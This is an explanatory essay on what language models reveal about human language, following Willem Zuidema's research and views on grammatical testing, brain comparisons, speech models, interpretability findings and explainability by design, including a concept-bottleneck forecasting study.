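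The case for the pairwise measure starts from the same observation. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, point out that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ but the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about $2^{-55}$, because the second has rarer words. Even an ideal statistical model would show a similar pattern. Probability depends on word frequency, length and plausibility as well as on grammar, and a minimal pair holds most of these other factors constant. Suppose that words and length alone account for −20 in pair A and −35 in pair B. Subtracting these amounts leaves 0 for both good sentences and −4 and −3 for the bad ones, so a threshold of −1 now separates the good sentences from the bad.

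Human judgements also depend on these other factors, so psychologists use controlled comparisons to study people too. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", GPT-2 always gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one when the subject was plural, and 79 percent of the time when the subject was singular. People get such verbs right about 85 percent of the time. Futrell and Mahowald also do not think researchers should simply ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, because a system can have grammatical knowledge without being able to report it.

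Pairwise tests are good evidence that grammar affects the probabilities a model assigns. Zuidema's objection applies when researchers also treat the difference in probability between the two sentences as the model's counterpart of a human judgement. The second sentence corrects for word frequency and length, and a human judge does not get that correction. To support the stronger conclusion, a model's scores should predict human ratings of single sentences, including across different types of sentence.

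Human judgements are not perfectly clear-cut either. In the original English BLiMP, a majority of raters agreed with the linguists' label for 96.4 percent of pairs, but individual raters agreed in only 88.6 percent of their judgements. Human ratings also help check the tests themselves. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined the effect of using language models, rather than people, to filter out faulty pairs. Among the BLiMP-NL pairs that human ratings supported, those the filter flagged were 13.4 percentage points harder for the tested models than those it accepted. Such a filter therefore tends to discard valid but difficult pairs. The practical effect was small in Dutch, where the filter flagged only 50 of the pairs that human ratings supported.

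### Comparing networks with brains and listeners

Agreement in output says little about what happens inside. Comparing the insides directly is difficult because a hidden state and a brain scan are lists of different lengths, and no number in one corresponds to a particular number in the other. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares patterns of similarity instead. Researchers present the same sentences to a model and to people. They calculate how similar each pair of sentences is within the model, do the same for the brain recordings, and correlate the two sets of results:

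$$r = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\bigl(\operatorname{sim}(m_i, m_j),\; \operatorname{sim}(b_i, b_j)\bigr)$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's hidden state for sentence $i$, and $b_i$ is the brain activity for the same sentence. If three sentences have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 in the model and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in the brain, a rank correlation would be 1, because the order is the same. But a high score does not show what the model and the brain have in common. It could be higher simply because long sentences resemble one another in both.

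Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Meets Blackbox*, applied the method to four language models and to brain scans of people reading a story. They also compared each model with itself as they varied how much preceding text it received, to find where in the network it combines information from several sentences. The models differed surprisingly strongly from one another. The scans seemed to contain a signal of shallow language processing, but the researchers found no evidence of the deeper processing that connects sentences. If the scans do not capture that deeper processing, comparing them with a model cannot show whether the model does it as people do.

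Fresen and colleagues, again including Zuidema, reported in 2024 that language models that represent syntactic structure more accurately are also more similar to brain activity. This is more informative than a similarity score alone because it links the similarity to knowledge of syntax. It is still a correlation, and models that are better at syntax may also be better in other ways.

Speech allows a more controlled comparison, because researchers can reuse experiments designed for human listeners. English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr". People who hear a sound halfway between l and r tend to hear whichever one English allows in that position. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, created such sounds and played them to Wav2Vec2, the speech transformer from the "clean pan" study. The model showed the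 same bias, which arose in its early transformer layers. Training it to transcribe speech strengthened the bias, but versions trained only on unlabelled recordings also had it, so the bias does not depend on spelling.

This study tests both the network's output and its representations. It shows that the network's internal states reflect a constraint that also affects human hearing, but it doesn't show that the brain applies the constraint in the same way. In the "clean pan" study, the correction appeared only in the last layers, so context can act at different stages even within one network.

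In *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models*, De Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema (2025) have since argued that linguists should pay more attention to speech models, and that text models solve a fundamentally different problem from the one human listeners face. Writing distinguishes "sun" from "son", which sound the same, but leaves open whether "Do you like coffee or tea?" is a yes-or-no question or asks for a choice, which intonation can show. Text also arrives already divided into words and letters, while a listener has to find the units in a continuous stream of sound. Speech models learn patterns of linguistic structure without being given such units in advance, unlike older network models of speech perception, which were given them. De Heer Kloots and colleagues also cite studies in which networks trained on music or environmental sounds behaved more like people,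 on some tests, than networks trained only on speech. This could mean that some of what helps people learn language comes from hearing in general.

### Has the model seen it before?

If a person correctly orders words they have never heard together, they must know something more general than a list of phrases. This inference is much harder to draw about a language model, because hardly any word combinations are new to it. *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024), which Zuidema co-authored, shows this for the order of adjectives. English speakers usually say "large wooden box" rather than "wooden large box", although the second is not exactly wrong and can be better when the contrast is with a plastic box.

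The researchers collected 9,396 sentences in which two adjectives describe a noun, and swapped the adjectives. Pythia's largest version, with 12 billion weights, gave the original order a higher probability in 91.7 percent of cases, or 88.1 percent without the rest of the sentence. Factors from linguistic theory did worse. How subjective the adjectives are, for example, predicted the order in 69.3 percent of cases. But counting which order was more frequent in Pythia's training text predicted it in 86.8 percent. That text contains about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and only 39 of the 9,396 adjective pairs never occur in it, too few to test how the finished model handles new combinations.

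They therefore went back to copies of the model saved during training and tracked which pairs it had already seen. Accuracy reached about 85 percent on pairs the model had not yet seen in either order, so the models do generalize and are not just repeating stored phrases. Accuracy on new pairs fell later in training, probably because the remaining pairs were harder.

Even this does not show that people generalize in the same way. The model had formed most of its preferences early in training, after about 2,000 steps, but by then it had processed some four billion tokens, far more than a child hears. People also reuse familiar combinations, but it is unclear how much they rely on memory here. Jumelet and colleagues note that nobody has the detailed human data needed to compare people's balance of memory and generalization with the model's.

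They therefore treat the models as tools that can suggest what to look for, not as explanations of adjective order. The actual preceding words strengthened the preference for the original order in 65.1 percent of cases, while words taken from other sentences did so in only 39.6 percent. Feature attribution pointed to words directly before the adjectives and to earlier words similar in meaning to the first adjective. Existing theories mostly consider the adjectives in isolation, so researchers could test whether this kind of context also affects people's preferences.

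### Can a language model be a theory of language?

Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that language models fail to explain human language. His main argument is about how much language a learner needs. English speakers accept a phrase like "the man that Ann saw and that Bill wrote about" but reject "the man that Ann saw and that Bill wrote about the war". If one of the joined clauses has a gap where "the man" belongs, the other needs one too. Given a longer pair of this kind, GPT-4 chose the wrong version in April 2023, and four earlier models had also failed on this rule. Children learn the rule from far less language than these models were trained on. Katzir says that a larger model that passed the test after even more training would not answer this objection, because the question is what a learner acquires from the amount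 of language a child gets.

Katzir also points out that many languages have this rule and no known language has its opposite, and sees nothing in the design of language models that would lead to such a pattern. Katzir further argues that people distinguish unlikely sentences from ungrammatical ones, while models have only likelihood. This goes further than Zuidema's objection to the pairwise measure, which is about how to test a model, not what it could represent. Finally, Katzir argues that people often correct their mistakes when they have more time, whereas a model's mistakes reflect flawed knowledge that extra time cannot repair. This last argument is less convincing now, because current models can work through a problem at length before answering, and often do better when they do.

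Futrell and Mahowald reject both conclusions like Katzir's and the opposite one, that language models have made linguistic theory obsolete. They treat language models as model systems, somewhat as biologists use other species to study processes that are hard to examine in people. Their article drew many commentaries. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) suggests that accepting the claim in its title could lead to breakthroughs in the science of language. *Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026) describes the models as good tools but says that calling them cognitive models overstates the case. Resnik imagines aliens who learn to write by reading everything people have ever written, and sees no reason to expect that their brains would work like ours.

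In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald say they would still want to study the aliens. A different mechanism for the same task can show which assumptions about the human mechanism were unnecessary. They cite experiments in which models learned English more easily than any of the "impossible" languages tested, which have rules unlike those of any human language. Networks can therefore have learning biases that suit human language without anyone building in a grammar. This result weakens Katzir's argument from the patterns shared across languages, although it does not explain the particular patterns he lists.

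Zuidema also takes a middle position. He calls it "lazy" to answer that language models are too large to teach us anything about human language. He, de Heer Kloots and Boersma agree with Futrell and Mahowald that neural networks can provide insights into human language and demonstrate that ideas which were once hard to formalize actually work. But *Black Big Boxes* calls the cognitive plausibility of current models questionable, because of the scale of their training and because their learning biases differ from human ones. Zuidema is therefore close to Resnik on what the models are, but closer to Futrell and Mahowald on how much researchers can learn from them. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the research should extend to audio.

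The objection about size is also the easiest to test. Researchers can train small models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears, and remove particular constructions from that text to see whether the models still learn the rule. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that the electricity for one such model costs about 36 cents. *Black Big Boxes* proposes training a model on text with no sentence that contains two adjectives in a row. If the model still put "large" before "wooden", it must have learned the order from how each adjective is used on its own. Katzir's argument would be considerably stronger if small models repeatedly failed to learn a rule that children master, and Futrell and Mahowald say they would find such a failure informative.

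## What has Zuidema said about understanding, explanation and risk?

Whether language models understand language is a separate question from whether they process it as people do. A model might understand language in its own way, or imitate people closely without understanding anything. The answer depends largely on what "understand" means. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the dispute to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, which experiments alone are unlikely to settle.

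Zuidema discussed neural networks in interviews in 2020 and 2023 but did not say in either whether they understand language. He talked mostly about the problem that people do not understand the networks.

### What would count as understanding

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form, meaning the words themselves, cannot learn meaning. The argument is a priori, so neither a high test score nor a successful probe would count against it. It applies only to systems that learn from form alone, so it doesn't settle whether models that also train on images can learn meaning. The University of Amsterdam's July 2026 workshop *Do LLMs understand language?* presented Bender's and Geoffrey Hinton's views as the two poles of the debate. Bender calls language models "stochastic parrots" because, in her view, they reproduce statistical patterns without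 access to meaning.

Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, thinks the models do understand. R&D World quotes him as saying that people understand language "in much the same way as these large language models". He argues that researchers who explained language with symbolic rules never got their systems to work. He also says he designed his small 1985 language model as a theory of how people learn word meanings. But the success of neural networks shows only that their method works, and people could still understand language by a different method.

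In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take understanding to consist in seeing connections. They distinguish three levels of it, each corresponding to something researchers can look for inside a network. They think it is a mistake to look for a single answer to whether a whole model understands.

At the lowest level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in the hidden states of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. The pattern also affects the output, because when the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was itself the bridge.

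The next level is keeping track of facts, including facts that change. The main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the board or the rules. Each move traps the opponent's discs between two of the player's own and changes their colour, so one move can alter many squares. Li and colleagues could not read the board from the hidden states with linear probes, although more powerful probes had error rates as low as 1.7 percent. The linear probes had failed only because of their labels. When Nanda and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, linear probes worked almost perfectly. Both teams also changed the network's internal board, and the network switched to moves that were legal on the altered board.

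At the highest level, a model finds a principle that connects many facts. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The network first memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to solve new sums almost perfectly. It had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle with 113 steps. For a sum $a + b$, it in effect gives each possible answer $c$ the score

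$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ is the speed of rotation, and the network uses five different speeds. At $k = 1$, the right answer, 13, scores 1, but its neighbours 12 and 14 score 0.998. At a speed of, say, $k = 10$, the neighbours drop to 0.85, but the wrong answers 2 and 24 score 0.99. Only 13 scores high at every speed, so adding up the scores singles it out. As with the Amsterdam GRU and its running total, the network found a general method that few people would have thought of.

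Large models rarely rely on one such method. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of the total with separate mechanisms for the final digits. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix", in which good mechanisms operate alongside shortcuts and memorised answers. In one study of logical arguments, researchers found a part of the network that handled the logical form correctly, but other parts that respond to content could outweigh it. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. So the same model may understand one problem and use a shortcut on the next. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding them.

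Much of this evidence comes from small networks and from models that are several generations old. It is still strong evidence against the idea that language models only tally which words follow which. It is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, who could accept every experiment and reply that connections between symbols are not yet meaning. For example, the list of moves in an Othello game fully determines the position on the board.

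### Explainable by hard work

In August 2020, Zuidema and Hupkes gave an interview to the Dutch newspaper Trouw. According to Amsterdam NLP, a web page about language-model research in the city, the interview was about the birth of a new field. Zuidema used Google Translate to translate a Dutch sentence about a doctor and "her" handbag into Turkish and back, and "her" became "his". Turkish uses the same word for both, and the system did not work out from the rest of the sentence that the doctor was a woman. He also recalled that Google Photos had labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Three years later it emerged that Google had simply blocked the category. Zuidema argued that if even Google could not remove such an error, the cause must be hard to find among possibly billions of parameters.

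Lawmakers in many countries wanted AI to be explainable by design, meaning built from the start so that its decisions can be explained. Self-driving cars were the standard example, since the public wants to know in advance what a car will do in an emergency. Zuidema thought the demand was understandable but mistaken. He said that a network that is free to learn gets much further, and that systems that have to meet the demand will not be good enough. He proposed accepting that AI is a black box and developing methods to investigate it afterwards, an approach he called "explainable by hard work".

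Zuidema compared correcting language models to developing medicines. He said that nobody knows in detail how antiviral drugs work, but researchers can still develop effective ones. In his comparison, correcting a prejudice in a translation system would be like giving it a drug, and would also have side effects. His group's later work on GPT-2 fits this, since retraining the model to reduce gender bias also made it worse at predicting text.

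Regulators approve a medicine for particular uses after trials, even if its mechanism is unclear. The comparison therefore implies that good test results could justify using a system that nobody can explain, though Zuidema did not draw this conclusion in the interview. His claim that explainability makes systems worse was also a general judgement, and he gave no measurements to support it.

### After ChatGPT

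In 2023 Zuidema co-wrote "ChatGPT: five priorities for research", a comment in *Nature*, with Eva van Dis, Johan Bollen, Robert van Rooij and Claudi Bockting. In it, they advised researchers on how to respond to conversational AI. He had also studied how to measure harmful biases in language models and how these biases develop during training.

In a November 2023 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Zuidema said it was pointless to play down language models or dismiss their output as plagiarism, because students, scientists and programmers were already using them. He wanted people to discuss the consequences instead, such as which jobs would change and what would happen to copywriters' self-worth.

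Zuidema thought the central problem was that a model does not store its knowledge in a form people can understand, which makes it hard to stop models from inventing facts and references or repeating stereotypes. In the Trouw interview he again described this problem, but he also hoped the government would pass laws requiring the use of language models to meet safety demands. That is different from demanding explanations, since a system could in principle pass safety tests without anyone knowing how it works.

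The interview also described logical reasoning and arithmetic as weaknesses of ChatGPT. When asked how long 30 T-shirts take to dry in the sun if five take five hours, ChatGPT answered 30 hours. Zuidema called logical reasoning one of the biggest challenges for language models, and thought that the field of logic, neglected in recent years, had become relevant again.

His group was developing probes for this purpose, called detectors in the interview. It used one to study how a model represents the difference between "The trains are running" and "The trains are not running". If researchers could find the negation inside the network, they might be able to intervene when the model reasons wrongly. The group also trained language models on logic puzzles it had generated and tried to discover how the models solved them. At the time of the interview, it had succeeded only with very simple puzzles,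 and Zuidema spoke of "baby steps".

Current models no longer make the T-shirt mistake. By late 2026 the strongest models were solving research problems in mathematics that had been open for decades. Scientists outside mathematics have noticed the change too. In *Wat als AI heel goed in wetenschap blijkt te zijn?*, a column for the University of Amsterdam's magazine, van der Maas writes that systems such as Claude and Gemini can produce whole models and papers within hours. When he asked Claude for a simulation to test an explanation of a pattern in reading data, it also suggested a mathematical approach.

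Zuidema's concern about unreadable knowledge does not depend on the T-shirt puzzle, because a model can reason well while its parameters remain hard to interpret. Better reasoning may make the problem more urgent, since people will rely on the models for decisions they cannot easily check.

In both interviews, the dangers Zuidema named were already visible, such as prejudice and invented facts. Hinton has put more weight on a future danger. In 2025 he told an audience that AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. Neither interview with Zuidema discusses that possibility.

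### Building concepts into a network

A year after the second interview, Zuidema co-authored a study that tried to do what he had advised against requiring in 2020. It uses a concept bottleneck, a design in which a network must first represent its input as concepts that people understand and then base its answer on them. For example, a network that identifies birds might first have to classify wing colour and beak shape. If it gets the bird wrong, a person can check which concept caused the mistake and correct it.

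Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, applied a looser version to Autoformer, a transformer that forecasts series of numbers such as electricity use. They divided one layer into three parts. They trained the first to resemble the forecasts of a simple linear model and the second to resemble the hour of the day, and left the third unconstrained. They also removed the residual connection around this layer, which could have let information bypass the concepts.

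The training minimised a combination of two errors:

$$L = 0.7\,L_{\text{forecast}} + 0.3\,(1 - \bar{S})$$

$L_{\text{forecast}}$ is the forecast error, and $\bar{S}$ is the average similarity between the first two parts and their concepts. The similarity measure runs from 0 to 1 and works much like representational similarity analysis.

The table shows the forecasting errors for the version with the bottleneck in the feed-forward block. Lower is better.

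| Data | With bottleneck | Without bottleneck | Simple linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.207 | 0.280 | 0.497 |
| Traffic | 0.393 | 0.619 | 0.420 |
| Weather | 0.271 | 0.269 | 0.006 |
| Illness | 3.661 | 3.405 | 1.027 |
| Exchange rates | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.082 |
| Power equipment | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.034 |

The bottleneck reduced the error on two datasets and increased it on four, by between about 1 and 12 percent. A second version, with the bottleneck in the attention heads, did worse than the ordinary network on five of the six. Van Sprang and colleagues describe performance as "mostly unaffected" but also write that models with bottlenecks typically did slightly worse, which fits these results better.

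These results suggest that models can be explainable by design without losing much performance, but they are a weak test of what Zuidema said in 2020. The simple linear model, which is easy to explain, beat both transformers on four of the six datasets, so there was little performance to sacrifice on such data. Language is a much harder case, because nobody has a short list of concepts that would be enough to predict the next word.

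The bottleneck had a practical benefit. The researchers gave the electricity forecasting model timestamps that were wrong by up to 23 hours, then replaced only the bottleneck's hour-of-day component with its values for the correct time. In the feed-forward version, this improved the forecasts for every timestamp error and brought them close to their original quality without retraining. In the attention version, the same repair made the forecasts worse when the error was small. The repair also requires knowing how far off the timestamps are.

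Training did not make the parts identical to their concepts. In the feed-forward version, the similarity was 0.61 for the linear model and 0.77 for the hour of the day. The free part can carry information that no concept covers, and it appeared to pick up rapid fluctuations in electricity use. So even a network with built-in concepts needs some of the later investigation that Zuidema called hard work.

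### When the explanation is not good enough

In December 2025, Zuidema spoke at a course held at the consultancy Deloitte, according to InDeep's *Events*. He discussed how researchers can produce explanations that are both comprehensible and faithful, meaning true to what the network actually did, when the input or output is very large. These aims conflict, and an accurate explanation can still be useless to the person who needs it. For example, a faithful account of how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 would have to cover several mechanisms working at once, some of which a short account would have to leave out.

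WeesperNieuws paraphrases Zuidema's most recent position in its announcement of his October 2026 talk in Weesp. According to the newspaper, he thinks users should be able to understand how a model reaches its result, and "the computer says so" is not enough. This understanding becomes more important for citizens, consumers and developers as AI spreads to more areas. Developers can take explainability into account when they program a system. If a system cannot be explained well enough, AI may not be suitable for that application.

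This condition is compatible with Zuidema's 2020 request that the public accept the black box, although it may sound like a reversal. In 2020 he objected to a rule about how developers build AI, because he expected the rule to produce worse systems. The 2026 condition concerns where people use AI, and an explanation could satisfy it whether that explanation was built into the system or came from later study. For instance, a bank could refuse to let an unexplained model decide on loans while researchers continued to build and study such models.

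His emphasis has changed, though. In the 2020 interview he also discussed whether unexplainable systems should be used, but he stressed the drawbacks of a proposed rule that would have kept unexplainable self-driving cars off the road. By 2026 he was willing to give up an application if the explanation fell short. He also seems more optimistic about explainability by design, which he now presents as something developers can do, and the bottleneck study gives him some reason for that.

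The condition has little practical effect until somebody decides how good an explanation has to be. An engineer fixing a forecast may only need to know which part of the network represents the time of day. Someone whose loan application a model rejected needs to know what would have changed the decision, which a probe that reads a concept from a hidden state cannot show.
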